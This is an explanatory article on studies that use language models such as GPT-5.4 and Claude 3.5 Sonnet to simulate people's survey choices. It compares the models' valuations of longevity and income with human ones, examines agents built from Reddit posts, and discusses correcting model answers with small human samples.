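When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued a longer life, relative to income, 44% more than people did. When it reasoned first, the gap was 126%. Suppose people treat a 1% longer life, about nine months, as equivalent to 2% more income. For a household on $60,000, those months would be worth $1,200 a year to people. The model's direct answers would imply about $1,730, and its answers after reasoning about $2,720.

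The 2% in this example is invented because the paper gives no human figure. It sets every human weight to 1 and reports the model's weights as multiples of the human weights, so it doesn't show how much income people would give up for an extra year or how widely that amount varies. The survey was designed to estimate this distribution, but the paper cites the companion study containing it as an unpublished manuscript.

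The researchers also tested six older or smaller OpenAI models. The last two columns of the table show how far each model's valuation was above or below the human one.

| Model | Agrees with a random person | Value of a longer life | Weight on hardship at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 66% | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 68% | +126% | +75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −5% | +20% |
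| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | −72% | +34% |
| o3 | 68% | +42% | +76% |
| o4-mini | 65% | +21% | +65% |

Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.4's direct answers give valuations within 50% of the human ones, and that the differences aren't statistically significant. But the standard errors are large. For longevity, the 95% range runs from about 2% below the human value to 91% above it, so the model could still value extra years almost twice as much as people do.

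The models that predict people's choices best aren't the ones with the most accurate trade-offs. GPT-4o valued longevity most like people do but predicted their choices less well than GPT-5.4, and reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions while making its valuations worse. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition. Someone with no human data wouldn't know which row of the table to trust.

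The order of the stories affected both people and GPT-5.4. When the model answered directly, the effect was about five times as strong as in people and went in the opposite direction. With reasoning, the effect was 1.7 times as strong as in people and went in the same direction.

### One typical American

GPT-5.4's answers clearly vary less than people's, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They estimate that the model answers at random only 9% of the time when it chooses directly, so it picks its preferred life in about 96 of 100 runs. On a pair that splits people 71 to 29, such a model would be far from the human distribution even if it favoured the life most people chose. Models' default answers to everyday requests show a similar lack of variety.

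Telling the model about each person, which might have restored some of the variety, barely changed agreement. The researchers first added the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then their answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and the importance of a long life. With all this information, agreement rose from 66% to 68% for direct answers but fell from 68% to 67% with reasoning.

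The model used the information, since its choices changed more than they would have from simply repeating the question, but the changes weren't the right ones. One explanation the researchers give is that much of the text models learn from reveals little about its writer, so a model has few chances to learn which kinds of people prefer what. The profiles may also have contained little useful information, since age and gender hardly predicted people's preferences in the Reddit dilemmas.

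### The revelation conjecture

The study is based on what Abdel Haq and colleagues call the revelation conjecture, the idea that if a model answers as a member of some population, the preferences estimated from its answers carry information about that population's real preferences. The weakest version requires only that the estimates for the model and the population be related, while the strongest requires them to be equal apart from sampling error. The conjecture can hold for one population or type of choice and fail for another, and it doesn't require the model to understand the people it answers as.

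The main objection is that a model may only recognise which story sounds happier. This follows from the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" (Bender et al., 2021), imitating patterns in text without representing what the text describes. A model could learn that weddings and loyal friends appear in cheerful writing, and that failed adoptions don't, without learning how much income people would give up to have a loyal friend or avoid a failed adoption.

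The researchers estimated how much each of the 28 stories was worth, setting aside the details they varied. GPT-5.4's direct valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the human valuations. But the stories differ in tone as well as content, so a model that judged only tone might also do well.

The effects of income and age at death are harder to explain this way, because changing $83,000 to $100,000 hardly affects a story's tone. A model that treated larger numbers as better would favour both more money and more years, but it wouldn't necessarily trade one for the other at the right rate. In a preliminary test, the researchers tried 100 combinations of income and lifespan for one life in each of three pairs. GPT-4o was generally more likely to choose that life as its income and length increased, though the pattern was noisy in one pair.

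So the models do more than judge tone, but the wide range of trade-offs in the table is a reason to doubt that they can reliably estimate the human rate. To test the effect of tone directly, one could describe the same life warmly and then flatly, with identical facts. If the tone changed the model's choices much more than people's, the objection would hold for a large part of the result. If it changed both equally, the model would be predicting people well because it shares their bias, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

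### Agents built from a person's own posts

Years of a person's writing might help a model predict their choices, even though a few facts about the person didn't help GPT-5.4. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built agents to stand in for 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. They collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each member. For each question, software searched the member's posts for relevant passages and added them to the agent's prompt.

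To test the agents, Xuan and colleagues found 163 reviews in which a member compared two features and stated a preference, such as one type of screen over another. The agent had to predict the preference using only earlier posts. They report an accuracy of 87.73%, compared with 50% for random guessing. But they also report 149 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, which would be 91.4%. An accuracy of 87.73% would mean 143 correct answers, so one of the figures must be wrong.

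Random guessing is a weak baseline. If 80% of the reviews preferred the more popular feature, a model that knew nothing about the individual could score 80% by always choosing it. The researchers found that agents without access to the posts gave similar answers for everyone. This shows that the posts changed the agents' answers, but not how much they improved accuracy. Some members may also have stated the same preference in an earlier post, in which case the agent only had to find it.

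The agents then chose between complete monitors that differed in five features. Screen type mattered most, with 33% of the total importance, followed by resolution with 29%. The researchers didn't ask the real members to make these choices, and they call this their most fundamental limitation. Price wasn't one of the five features, so the results can't show what anyone would pay for a better screen.

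### When a new price changes more than the price

The agents preferred 4K monitors to sharper 8K ones. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of 8K content and the powerful hardware 8K requires. The listed features included neither, so if this explanation is right, changing the resolution also changed what the agents assumed about the rest of the buyer's situation.

According to Wang and colleagues, Gui and Toubia warned in 2023 that models tend to make unintended assumptions about details of a choice that the prompt leaves out. If those assumptions change along with the feature a researcher is testing, the researcher can't tell whether the feature or the assumptions changed the answer.

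Suppose a researcher wants to know how a higher price affects sales of a bottle of cola. The researcher gives the model a price, $3 or $6, and asks whether a shopper would buy the bottle. The model might answer as if the $3 bottle were in an ordinary shop and the $6 bottle in an airport, where every drink is expensive. The invented figures below show what could happen.

| Price and setting | Shoppers who buy |
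|---|---|
| $3 in an ordinary shop | 60% |
| $6 in the same shop | 20% |
| $6 in an airport | 50% |

Doubling the price in the same shop cuts sales by 40 percentage points. The simulation shows a drop of only 10 points because it compares the first row with the third, and the imagined move to an airport adds back 30. Running it thousands more times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

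Specifying the shop, the usual price and the prices of other drinks would help, but no prompt can specify everything, and each added detail makes the result apply to fewer situations. People answering a survey also fill in missing details. The simulation goes wrong when the model's assumptions differ from theirs, or when both differ from the situation the researcher has in mind.

This problem is less likely in the life-story study. Its stories describe each person's work, family and death, and incomes stay within a plausible range for the occupation, so a higher income doesn't suggest a different career. The instructions also state that all amounts are in today's money. Otherwise, a reader might assume that $40,000 bought far more in a story set decades ago.

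### Correcting a model with a small human sample

If a model's assumptions distort its answers in a regular way, a small number of human answers can reveal the pattern. Wang and colleagues developed a method that uses one set of questions answered by both people and a model, and a larger set answered only by the model. The method uses the first set to estimate how likely people are to choose each option, given the model's answer and the options' features. It then substitutes these probabilities for the model's answers in the larger set.

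In a simplified example, people choose option A 60% of the time when the model chooses A, and 30% of the time when the model chooses B. The model then picks A in 80% of the new questions. Taken at face value, this suggests that 80% of people would choose A, but the corrected estimate is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

This can work even when the model is wrong. If the model always chose the option people reject, the correction would learn to reverse its answers.

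Wang and colleagues tested the method on the vaccine survey, combining 50 to 200 human choices with 1,000 answered only by GPT models. It reduced the human data needed by 24.9% to 79.8% compared with using human data alone. Simply pooling the human and model answers did not reduce the human data needed, and with most models the error grew as more model answers were added. The method also beat the alternatives in a second test, on choices between sports cars.

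Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, applied a similar correction to a much larger survey of online shoppers' delivery choices. Their baseline was an estimate from a human sample containing 10% of the data. Adding corrected answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the average percentage error by 16.6 percentage points. Adding uncorrected answers, which had not helped in the vaccine study, lowered it by 8.4 points. Using the model's answers alone gave a slightly higher error than the baseline.

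The same team, mostly at Amazon, also tried to reproduce a field experiment in which shoppers saw new features on faster delivery options. The features reduced the share of orders using same-day delivery by 0.60 percentage points, give or take 0.08. The researchers had a model play thousands of invented customers choosing delivery options, then used human results from 10% of regions to decide how much weight to give each customer. For the remaining regions, they estimated a reduction of 0.65 points, give or take 0.10.

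These corrections rely on the new questions resembling the ones people answered. A sample of shoppers who saw cola at $3 and $6 could show that the model underestimates the effect of that price rise. But the sample would be a poor guide for correcting the model's predictions at $12, because the model might answer as if the setting had changed again.
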